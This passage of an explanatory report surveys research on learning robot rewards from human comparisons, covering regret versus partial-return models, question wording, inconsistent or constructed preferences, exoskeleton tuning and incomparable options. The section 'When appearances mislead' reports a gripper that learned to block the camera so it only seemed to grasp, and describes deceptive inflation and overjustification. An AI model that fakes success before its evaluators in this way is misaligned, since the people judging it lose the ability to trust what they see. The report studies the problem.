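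Regret predicted these answers better than partial return, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69). The typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was about 57% with regret and 54% with partial return. The difference is real but small, and neither model predicted people well. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. But the game had no chance events, so we can't tell from it whether people were judging decisions or prospects.

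The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With larger sets, both models did well, but the partial-return model did so only because the researchers had collected extra clips to help it. Without those clips, it produced driving that was worse than random.

Answers about outcomes can also leave out information that the robot needs. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who compares outcomes and never makes a mistake gives the same answers in both cases: winning is better than 0, and 0 is better than losing. Someone who compares decisions would choose the gamble in the first case and refuse it in the second. (If the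 person sometimes makes mistakes, their frequency also gives the robot some information about how much each outcome is worth.)

### When the program assumes partial return anyway

Programs that assume partial return often work, which is odd if partial return fits people poorly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. When people judge decisions, a program that assumes partial return learns the *advantage* of each decision instead of their reward function. The advantage is the regret with a minus sign, so in the van example the main road gets 0, the side street −3 and the lane −3.5.

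A robot that treats these numbers as rewards will still choose the main road. If the robot learns the advantage perfectly, the best behaviour is the same as under the true reward. Learning can be faster, because the robot sees immediately how good each decision was, while the true reward may arrive much later. This may explain why, in experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human feedback sometimes trained a simulated robot better than the true reward did. They suggested that people's answers might produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

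In practice, the program learns the advantage only approximately, and an error that adds the same constant to the reward for every step can be serious. When two clips have the same length, this constant doesn't change which clip has the higher total, so the program can't detect it from people's answers. If the best decision at every point scores 0.1 instead of 0, the van can collect reward forever by driving around the block and never deliver the parcel. If the best decision scores −0.1, every extra step lowers the total, so the van will try to end the task early even when it should keep working.

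Knox and colleagues reduced this error by including clips that continue after the task ends, with a reward of zero for each extra step. This improved behaviour considerably in 30 simulated grid worlds, but some bias towards finishing or not finishing remained. They conclude that assuming partial return is usually not ruinous, but advise against relying on it.

A learned advantage is also harder to reuse as a reward in new situations, because it depends on the situation in which people gave their answers. The side street scored −3 because it led away from the customer. If the next customer lives on that street, a van following the true reward would go there, but the learned score would still count against it.

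### A good decision for a better driver

Segment regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that the robot will make the best possible decisions after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a system on people's judgements.) In their example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a person who judges decisions by that standard will prefer it. But a car trained on that preference may take the cliff road and, if it steers imperfectly, drive off the edge.

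A smaller version of the example shows when this happens. A safe action earns 0. A risky one leads to a second decision, where the right choice earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. If the robot chooses wrongly with probability q, the risky action earns 10 − 20q on average. A perfect robot would earn 10 from it, but a robot that is wrong more than half the time would do better with the safe action. Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that people should judge each action by what this robot will be able to do after training.

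The test of this idea used simulated people and a robot that took random actions at a fixed rate while crossing a grid with cliffs. The simulated people chose as if the robot's error rate were 0, 10, 30 or 50%. At three of the four true error rates, the robot did best when people assumed the correct rate. The robot with a 10% error rate did best when people assumed it was perfect. Underestimating the error rate did limited harm. At a true rate of 30%, the average return was −3.70 when people assumed the correct rate and −4.07 when they assumed a perfect robot. Overestimating it could do much more harm. A perfect robot's return fell from 7.92 to 1.71 when people assumed a 30% error rate.

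People's beliefs about a robot also affect their answers. In a driving study, one group first watched a car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The analysis covered 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no introductory video.

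Everyone saw the same clips, so a program that attributes every answer to the person's reward function would infer that these groups value safety differently. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the robot's known limitations and showing them recent examples of its behaviour as training continues.

### Getting people to judge the intended quantity

Designers can change the choice model to fit people, or try to get people to answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Using the delivery game again, they tested three interventions. For each, separate groups received a version that encouraged answers based on partial return, a version that encouraged answers based on segment regret, or neither.

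In the first experiment, the researchers showed one group the van's "score" beside each clip and another group its "opportunity cost", which is its regret. They didn't tell either group to use the number. Displaying these numbers can't work in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function that the robot is trying to learn, but the experiment shows how easily people can be influenced.

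In another experiment, people learned to calculate the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". The biggest possible final score is the van's current score plus the most it could still earn. It ranks clips that begin in the same place in the same order as regret does. People practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and were then asked directly which path had the higher value. In a follow-up, people trained on the van and then compared clips of a spaceship with different rewards.

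The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. There, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to try to get people to judge paths by the change in expected return.

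The table shows how often people chose the clip that scored better on the intended quantity. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| Intervention | Intended quantity | People (intervention / control) | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3%* |
| Showing the number | Segment regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8%* |
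| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5%* |
| Training | Segment regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4%* |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3%* |
| Training, then a new game | Segment regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2%* |
| Rewording | Segment regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, with chance events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
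| Rewording, with chance events | Segment regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Training people to use partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training them to use regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. Those who had learned regret found it harder to stay focused and rated themselves worse at the calculation. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already chose the lower-regret clip 73% of the time. People may do better judging decisions by intuition than trying to calculate regret.

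Rewording the question had smaller effects, one of them unintended. In the game with tunnels, asking which path people would prefer to start with was meant to encourage answers based on change in expected return. It didn't do that to a significant degree, but it did make people's answers fit the regret model significantly better. A designer can't assume that other people will read a question the way its author does. The researchers chose the two questions in the main rewording experiment by voting among themselves on several candidates, and only one of the two worked.

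Each group in these experiments had only nine or ten participants, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers. The significance tests compared individual answers, so they probably overstate how confident we can be that other people would respond the same way. The researchers also excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the main rewording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

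In most of the experiments, the robot also learned a better reward function when people's answers fitted its choice model more closely. The clearest exception was the first experiment that trained people to use partial return. Their answers matched the model much better than the control group's, but the resulting driving was comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial-return answers can reveal, such as the unknown constant, so the robot may not learn enough even when people answer exactly the question the program assumes.

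### Clarifying the question or shaping the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could partly check this because they had assigned everyone the same rewards. If the robot learned those rewards more accurately, the intervention had made the answers more useful. A homeowner has no assigned rewards, so nobody could tell whether a similar intervention had helped them express a preference or given them a new one.

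The participants' ratings suggest that the difference matters. After the first training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the rule based on regret and 4.2 for the one based on partial return. People followed both rules about equally often, so many were choosing clips they didn't think were better. This is harmless in a game if the program knows which rule they were using, but a robot in a home might mistake an answer someone gave only to follow instructions for their real opinion.

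Instructions can reasonably specify which part of a situation people should judge. "Consider only what happens in the clip" and "assume the arm may slip afterwards" clarify the question without favoring speed or safety. But an instruction such as "the safer motion is the better one" decides the trade-off the robot is supposed to learn. Showing people a score carries the same risk because the score already reflects someone's view of how much each feature should count.

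It may also help to ask about outcomes and decisions separately, since a program could learn from both kinds of answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that an answer about outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while an answer about decisions shows that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

### When appearances mislead

Rewording the question doesn't help if the person can't see what happened. One simulated gripper, trained with the method of Christiano and colleagues, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. People judging the video rewarded this behavior. Adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to see solved the problem in that case.

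*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when people judge a clip without seeing everything that happened. In its model, people judge the clip by the reward they expect, given what they saw and what might have happened out of view. Suppose a successful grasp is worth 10 points. If the hand blocks the camera and the person is 90% sure that it holds the object, they value the clip at 9 even if the hand is empty. A motion that succeeds in plain view 80% of the time is worth only 8 on average. Training on such answers will favour the motion that hides the failure.

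Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, in which a robot performs worse to look better. For example, an arm might waste time holding a coffee cup up to the camera to show that it hasn't spilled anything, although its owner would rather have the coffee sooner. If the program has an accurate model of what the person could see and how they fill in the gaps, it can sometimes correct for these effects. But if two outcomes always look the same, comparing videos may never reveal how much the person cares about the difference, whereas adding a second camera or a sensor in the gripper could.

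Good behaviour can also look bad. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The volunteers might have disliked clumsy motion itself, in which case their answers were right and the reward was incomplete. Or they might have taken clumsiness as a sign that the arm was about to fail, in which case they were judging its chances of success. The robot could test this by showing the complete attempt, so that people can see whether the clumsy motion opens the window.

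The interface also showed each segment's total reward, which the researchers intended only as a guide for close choices. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people the same quantity without telling them to use it, the share of answers that followed it rose from 49% to 75%. The volunteers in the window study may therefore have relied on the numbers more than the researchers intended, so their real disagreement with the score could have been larger than it appeared.

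### Practical checks

A common precaution is to include questions with known answers. Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare normal driving with a car hitting a guardrail and with a car running a red light. They kept only people who strongly preferred the normal driving and were extremely confident about it. These and other quality checks reduced the sample from 259 people to 146.

Such questions catch people who aren't paying attention, but they don't show what attentive people are judging. Hitting a guardrail is a bad outcome and usually a bad decision, and it leaves the car with poor prospects, so people will reject it whichever of these they are judging. To tell the interpretations apart, the robot needs pairs for which the answer depends on the interpretation, and two of the van comparisons would be enough. The table shows how often a person should choose the main road under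 each interpretation, with β = 1.

| Comparison | Judging outcomes in the clip | Judging decisions | Judging prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road or side street | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Main road or clear lane | 50% | 97% | 1% |

This works only if the person knows the rewards in the test, as the participants in the delivery game did. Otherwise, someone who chooses the main road might not care about the letter. The person also needs to know that the lane is often blocked. A few such pairs in a practice game could show how someone interprets the question before the robot asks about their own preferences.

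Comprehension tests can check whether people understand the task. In the delivery game, one question was whether hitting a roadblock is ever a good choice. The correct answer is yes, because a short route with a small penalty can be better than a long detour. Someone who says no may be treating a small penalty as an absolute ban, and their comparisons would then exaggerate how much they dislike roadblocks.

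Asking people to restate the question in their own words is a quick check that needs no special clips. If someone says "you want to know which one gets there sooner" when the question was about the whole motion, the robot can explain it again before recording an answer. Asking what they expect the robot to do after the clip ends is also useful. Dandekar and colleagues showed people an introductory video, then had them write about the car's skills and what it still needed to learn. The comments were more negative when the video included a crash, so even a short written answer can reveal a belief that would affect later choices.

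People also need a way to say that they can't judge. Christiano and colleagues offered "equally good" and "unable to compare" as separate answers, and discarded the second kind. The distinction is sensible because someone whose view was blocked hasn't said anything about how the two motions compare. A sudden rise in "unable to compare" answers may mean the question is unclear. In the first training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the control group chose "can't tell" 27 times in 500 questions. People who had learned to calculate partial return chose it three times, and those who had learned the rule based on regret chose it nine times. But fewer "can't tell" answers don't necessarily mean better answers overall, since a simple rule makes it easy to choose even when the rule doesn't match what the person wants.

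A household robot can't exclude an owner who fails these checks, as researchers can exclude a study participant. When an owner gives an unexpected answer to a test question, the robot should show the clips again from another angle, or run them to the end, and ask why the owner chose that answer. Until it has an explanation, it should give the owner's earlier answers less weight, because the owner may have been answering a different question.

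## Working with people who cannot state what they want

A person can understand the robot's question perfectly and still have no settled answer to give. Imagine four people who watch the two coffee motions and all choose the slow, wide one:

- Maya recognises a comfortable motion when she sees one, but couldn't describe it.
- Tom always says he wants a fast robot. He has never lived with one, and it turns out that he hates watching a full cup fly past his laptop.
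- Carla has never thought about the matter. The first clip happens to show the laptop in close-up, so she decides that safety is important. A clip with a clock in it might have led her to choose speed.
- Dev doesn't mind how his coffee arrives. He picks an option because the robot is waiting for an answer.

With the usual choice model, the robot makes the same update after each of the four answers. That update is justified for Maya's and Tom's answers. Carla's answer depends partly on how the robot asked, and Dev has no preferences, so his answer isn't evidence of any.

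### Choosing by feel

Comparisons work well for people who cannot state what they want, and some of the clearest evidence comes from powered exoskeletons. Atalante, a leg exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints, can help people with impaired mobility walk. Engineers can calculate gaits that keep it upright, but they have no formula for comfort, and few wearers could say in centimetres what step length they want.

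In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) therefore asked wearers only whether they liked each walk more or less than the one before. Wearers could also answer "no preference" or ask for a longer or shorter step. The program considered 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, spaced widely enough for people to feel the difference. It modelled comfort with a Gaussian process, as in the mini-golf study. To choose the next gait, it drew one plausible comfort curve at random from the model and picked the step length where that curve was highest. With few answers to go on, the curves peaked in different places, so the program explored. Later, it mostly picked gaits the wearer was likely to enjoy.

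Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits. They then walked with the step lengths that the program rated highest, average and lowest, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as the program predicted, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. But the test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether they would choose the same gaits a week later. A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), handles many gait parameters by searching along one line through the possible settings at a time.

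Wearers can also adjust the controls themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 people use a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while they walked on a treadmill. Participants took about 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, typically after trying around 30 settings. Their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Walking took 16.6% less energy with these settings than when the motors produced no torque.

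Shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use, so a program that measured only energy couldn't have found the same settings. The wearers may have felt something that the sensors missed. Or many settings may have been about equally good and people stopped at the first comfortable one, since each person explored only about half the range the group covered. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports the first explanation, in which people who couldn't see the settings of an ankle exoskeleton reliably found their preferred one. They still recommend guiding people to explore more systematically.

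Even a reliable preference can change with the situation. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, studied nine adults who used an ankle exoskeleton at several walking speeds or an elbow exoskeleton with different loads and levels of fatigue. A robot that ignored these conditions could mistake a change of speed for a change of mind. Their program fits one reward function to settings and conditions together, with

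similarity = (similarity of settings) × (similarity of conditions)

An answer at one walking speed strongly affects the estimates for nearby speeds and has less effect on those for distant speeds. With five settings tried per condition, sharing answers in this way raised the correlation between the estimates and each person's full results from 0.64 to 0.72 for the ankle and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the elbow, compared with treating each condition separately. In simulations where preferences had little in common between conditions, sharing answers made the estimates worse.

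### Being wrong about what one wants

The robot could rely on Tom's choices, but not on his description of himself. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the study mentioned at the start of this report, found that people wanted a car to drive more timidly than they did. It also tested how well they knew their own driving style. The researchers recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. On a later day, the students rode through some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

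On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. But between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student, riding with a copy of their own lane change, said, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

In the same interview, students rated how much they liked each ride and how closely it resembled their own driving, so some may have called a ride theirs because they liked it. Either way, "drive like me" would be a poor instruction for the car. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that people misidentified their own style and rated it below two others.

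People can also misjudge the rules they set. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked 31 people to draw traffic rules on a map for a robot that carries materials around a factory. They could add one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid, and drew 21 rules on average. The program then treated each rule as having a price in seconds:

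cost of a path = travel time + sum of the prices of the rules it breaks

The program starts with penalties for breaking rules that are so high that the robot obeys every rule it can. It then shows the person two paths, with their travel times and the rules they break. Suppose one path respects a slow zone and takes 100 seconds, while the other ignores it and takes 70. If the person chooses the faster path, respecting the slow zone is worth at most 30 seconds to them; otherwise, it is worth at least 30. After the last question, the program uses the highest penalties that fit the answers, so it relaxes the rules as little as possible.

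Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one path that broke their own rules, and people chose the alternative path in 44% of rounds. The rules made tasks take 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules before the questions, and 1.55 times as long afterwards. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept alternatives for more of their tasks. Wilde and colleagues conclude that people hadn't realised how much time their rules would add.

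That is probably right, but a comparison can mislead people too. The screen showed the seconds saved, but not what it would be like to work beside a robot that cuts through a slow zone. The relaxed rules also made the robot's movements less predictable. When a choice contradicts a rule, the robot could show the person both and ask which to keep, instead of assuming that the choice reveals what they want. The robot shouldn't offer this option for rules that exist for legal or safety reasons.

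### Answers that form during the question

Carla's answer fits a pattern that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, in which people may choose A over B in a direct choice yet give B the higher value on a numerical scale. Someone might choose the slow, wide coffee motion in a comparison but score the fast one higher out of ten. A robot that collected both answers would receive contradictory evidence even though the person had made no careless mistake.

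In 1995 Slovic described this as the *construction of preference*. People build a preference when someone asks, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, because they don't have a complete ranking of options in their heads. This is why they respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", which mean the same thing. A robot could cause the same problem by describing a motion as "spill-free nine times out of ten" to one person and "spills one time in ten" to another.

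In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described people in Dev's position. He compared survey answers that the same people gave at different times and found a low correlation on several political issues. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to be answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a lot when "I don't know" is an option.

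Unlike Dev's answer, Carla's is still useful if the robot also records what drew her attention, because she does care about laptops once she thinks about them.

### Testing whether answers hold up

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type of response | How it arises | What they recommend |
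|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view while answering | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the task or the rating tool failed | Fix the tool or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's values or tastes | Learn from it |

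To tell them apart, they suggest four consistency tests: repeating the question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same value. None of these detects a person who consistently misreads the question (see the previous section).

They then looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets with 100-point scales. In the first, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same chatbot exchange scores at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

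These 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

The second dataset contained ratings of how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

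If inconsistency were random error around a shared average, removing the inconsistent raters would have had much less effect. But part of the link may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether a model trained without the inconsistent raters would be better. Demographic and personality data explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a designer couldn't solve the problem by choosing different people.

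### Asking about robots twice

In the companion-robot study by Xu and colleagues, each participant answered one scenario twice, and the first choice changed in 56 of the 99 usable pairs of answers. Answers about harm in general might be even less steady, because harm in general is often less concrete to judge than a robot's behaviour.

That is well above chance, but below the 49% of first choices that matched the most popular action in each scenario. On these figures, what a person chose a few minutes earlier would be no better a guide than what most people choose. This comparison is rough because the percentages come from different sets of questions. Xu and colleagues also warn that one repeated question per person can't separate unstable preferences from inattention. Some people may also have liked two actions about equally.

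Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, repeated more questions with fewer people. Ten participants looked at 1,800 scenes and chose which of five actions they would want a robot to take, selecting several if they liked them equally. They answered 20 of the scenes twice, and the repeats were not marked. The researchers measured consistency as the share of decisions to select or not select an action that stayed the same the second time. They gave more consistent participants more weight when averaging the benchmark's results.

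This precaution is sensible but weak. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, or about 45%. Someone who selected actions at random at that rate would repeat about half of their decisions, because 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. A person with no preferences would count about half as much as a perfectly consistent one. A single weight per person also can't show which subjects they have views on. Dev might be indifferent about coffee but adamant that the robot stay out of his bedroom.

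Two studies outside robotics repeated questions over longer periods. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later.

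| Study | What people judged | Consistency | If people answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Best of about ten robot actions | 43% | About 10% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Better of two chatbot answers | 68% | 50% or less |
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy pairs | Which patient gets the kidney | 99% | About 59% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial pairs | Which patient gets the kidney | 86% to 88% | About 59% |

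The kidney figures come from the larger of two studies. They show how often people gave their own most common answer, which is higher than the rate at which any two of their answers would agree. People had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, which suggests that accidental selections explain little of the variation. Models fitted to different sessions also made significantly different predictions, so some people may have changed how they weighed the patients' circumstances.

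In the chatbot study, people kept to 74% of the choices they had first marked as "much better" but only 59% of those they had marked as "slightly better". Asking how strongly someone prefers an option is therefore an easy way to estimate how likely they are to keep to that choice.

### Is there a stable answer underneath?

Most methods in this report treat inconsistent answers as noise around a fixed reward function. The best argument for this view is that people are inconsistent where the choice model predicts they will be. In the kidney study, participants almost never changed their answers to easy questions, and they changed them more often when they found the choice difficult. Inconsistent answers can also show how strong a preference is. With β = 1, someone who picks A 75% of the time has a reward difference of about 1.1 between the options, a weak but usable preference. Ghafouri and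 colleagues accept the noise interpretation for many constructed preferences. Where answers depend on wording or order, a designer could add terms for those effects to the choice model.

The opposing view is that inconsistent answers don't always hide a true preference, because a person may be unable to compare the options at all. Utility theory usually assumes *completeness*, meaning that a person can always say that one option is better or that the two are equal. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who helped to found the theory, questioned this assumption themselves. They also cite Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that forcing people to choose when they can't violates their rationality.

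Philosophers use a small improvement to distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. Suppose Carla can't choose between the slow, wide motion and the fast, direct one, and the robot then offers a version of the wide motion that is two seconds quicker. If the original motions were equally good to her, she should prefer the new version to the fast motion. If she clearly prefers the new version to the old one but still can't choose between it and the fast motion, the original two weren't equal, and she has no precise rate at which she trades safety for time.

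A defender of the noise view can reply that people compare similar things more accurately than dissimilar ones. Carla easily notices a two-second difference when nothing else changes, but loses track of it when safety changes as well. Both sides would also expect her to choose the wide motion if it were sped up enough, since a wide motion that was just as fast would be better in every way. So a single test of this kind can't decide between the two views.

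The two views differ more in what they recommend. Asking ten more times gives the robot a better estimate if inconsistency is noise, but if Carla has no exchange rate, the robot gets a precise estimate of something that doesn't exist. As with the ten evenly split answers about noise, it would then confidently choose a compromise based on a trade-off Carla never agreed to.

People may also form preferences by reflecting and by living with the results. If Carla comes to like the fast motion after a week with it, she didn't have that preference when she gave her earlier answers, so they weren't noisy reports of it. A program can allow for this by letting the weights drift and discounting old answers. But if its own questions changed her preference, perhaps by showing the laptop in close-up, the program would still treat the change as independent of them.

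It helps a designer to know whether answers change at random or with the wording of the question. Averaging works for random changes, but averaging many answers to the same wording makes the robot's estimate more certain without removing the bias from that wording. The harm ratings suggest that wording can have large effects, but nobody has shown how large they are for robot motions.

### Learning from "I can't compare these"

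Most programs that allow people to say they can't choose discard the answer. Drago and colleagues treat it as evidence. They give each option a separate reward for each objective, such as safety and speed, and let the person answer "A", "B", "equal" or "can't compare". With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be A's advantage over B on each. Their model then gives every answer a score:

score("A") = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

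score("B") = −(d₁ + d₂) / 2

score("equal") = a

score("can't compare") = c |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + b

The probability of an answer is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four answers. The constants a and b set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and c sets how strongly a conflict between the objectives affects them. The next table uses a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1.

| A's advantage (safety, speed) | "A" | "B" | "Equal" | "Can't compare" |
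|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better on both (3, 3) | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| The same on both (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| Much safer, much slower (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| Much safer, slightly slower (3, −1) | 12% | 2% | 12% | 74% |

A model with a single reward would treat the second and third rows alike, because the advantages add up to zero in both. This model distinguishes a pair of similar motions from a pair with opposite strengths, so the robot can learn from a "can't compare" answer where the person's objectives conflict.

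In the last row, the model with these settings predicts that people can't compare the options, but many people would happily give up a little speed for a lot of safety. A smaller c would describe them better, so the robot would need to learn c for each person. The model also assumes that people say they can't compare options because their objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues note that people may also say this because the question is ambiguous or they lack information.

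Learning becomes harder too. With a single reward and the Bradley-Terry model, the training loss is convex in the difference in reward. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats all four answers sensibly can have this property, because "can't compare" looks the same whether A is safer and B faster or the reverse. Training may therefore settle on an explanation that isn't the best one.

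The result is also a set of behaviours instead of a single best one. This set, the *Pareto front*, contains every behaviour that the robot can't improve on one objective without making it worse on another. Someone still has to choose from it, as with the separate verdicts on speed and hygiene that Torne and colleagues collected. This may be an advantage for Carla, because she can look at a few good options and pick one for today, and the robot doesn't have to assume that her earlier answers settled the choice.

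### Studies that supply the goal

Many of the experiments in this report can't show how often robots will meet someone like Carla or Dev, because the researchers told participants what to want. They did this in the user studies of CRED and FLEX, the tests by Merker and colleagues, and the delivery game. Bıyık and colleagues didn't assign a goal, but they had people rank the features first, which may have created some of the preferences the robot then learned.

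When researchers assign participants a goal, they can measure how accurately the robot has learned it. But participants who are unsure can consult their instructions, which a homeowner doesn't have. These studies are best read as tests of how well a method works for people who already know what they want. The exoskeleton and driving-style studies come closer to ordinary life because participants judged their own comfort.

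Researchers could test a method without assigning people goals by repeating some questions after a few days. They could then compare how often the robot predicts the later answers correctly with how often people repeat their earlier ones. The robot can be right more often than people repeat themselves. If someone picks A over B 80% of the time, two of their answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a robot that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time. A robot that scores above the repeat rate may therefore still have room to improve.

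### What the robot can do

The pattern of someone's answers can suggest which problem the robot is facing.

| What the robot observes | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Steady choices that the person can't explain | They know what they like by feel | Keep using comparisons, or let them adjust the motion directly |
| Steady choices that break a stated rule | They misjudged the rule or what it costs | Show the rule and its cost, and ask which to keep |
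| Answers that change with the speed, load or time of day | The preference depends on the situation | Record the conditions with each answer |
| Answers that change with wording or order | The preference is still forming | Ask in several ways, offer a trial and ask again later |
| Answers that change without any pattern, even when the options differ clearly | They don't care or aren't paying attention | Check whether they mind, then stop asking and use a safe default |

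Repeating a question takes the person's time, so the robot should repeat only those whose answers could change what it does. It makes sense to start with answers that people marked as slight preferences, because these are less likely to last. The robot should wait long enough for the person to forget their answer, and swap the order of the clips. One repeat proves little, since someone who picks between two options at random will match their earlier answer half the time. Four repeats would all match it by chance only one time in 16.

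The robot should also accept "unsure" as an answer and ask why. If the person sees no difference, the robot can treat the options as equal or show them more clearly. If each option is better in its own way, the person's goals conflict, and the robot could use a model with several objectives. If the person says "I don't mind", the robot has a reason to stop asking about that preference. Someone who says "I'd have to try it" needs to try the options rather than watch another video of them.

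Tom went wrong by responding to his idea of the robot's behaviour. A trial lets people respond to the behaviour itself. The robot could carry a covered cup by the fast route for a few days, then by the slow route for a few more. People may come to like whichever route they got used to first, so the robot should return to the first route before asking them to decide.

Until the person's answers become consistent, the robot should favour choices that are easy to undo. If Carla turns out to prefer speed, she will have lost a few seconds per cup after a week of the slow route, whereas a single spill could destroy her laptop. The robot can therefore use the slow route without concluding that she prefers it. It also shouldn't count her silence as an answer, because she may not know there is a faster route.

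## Deciding when to stop and whether to trust the learned reward

Each question takes the person's time, and later answers usually give the robot less information than the first few, so at some point the robot should stop asking and start working. Whether the learned reward is good enough to act on is a separate matter, and the robot's confidence is a poor guide to it.

### When another answer isn't worth its cost

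In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give every question Q a cost c(Q), measured in bits so that the program can subtract it from the information gain:

value of Q = information gain of Q − c(Q)

The robot asks the question with the highest value, and stops when even that value is negative.

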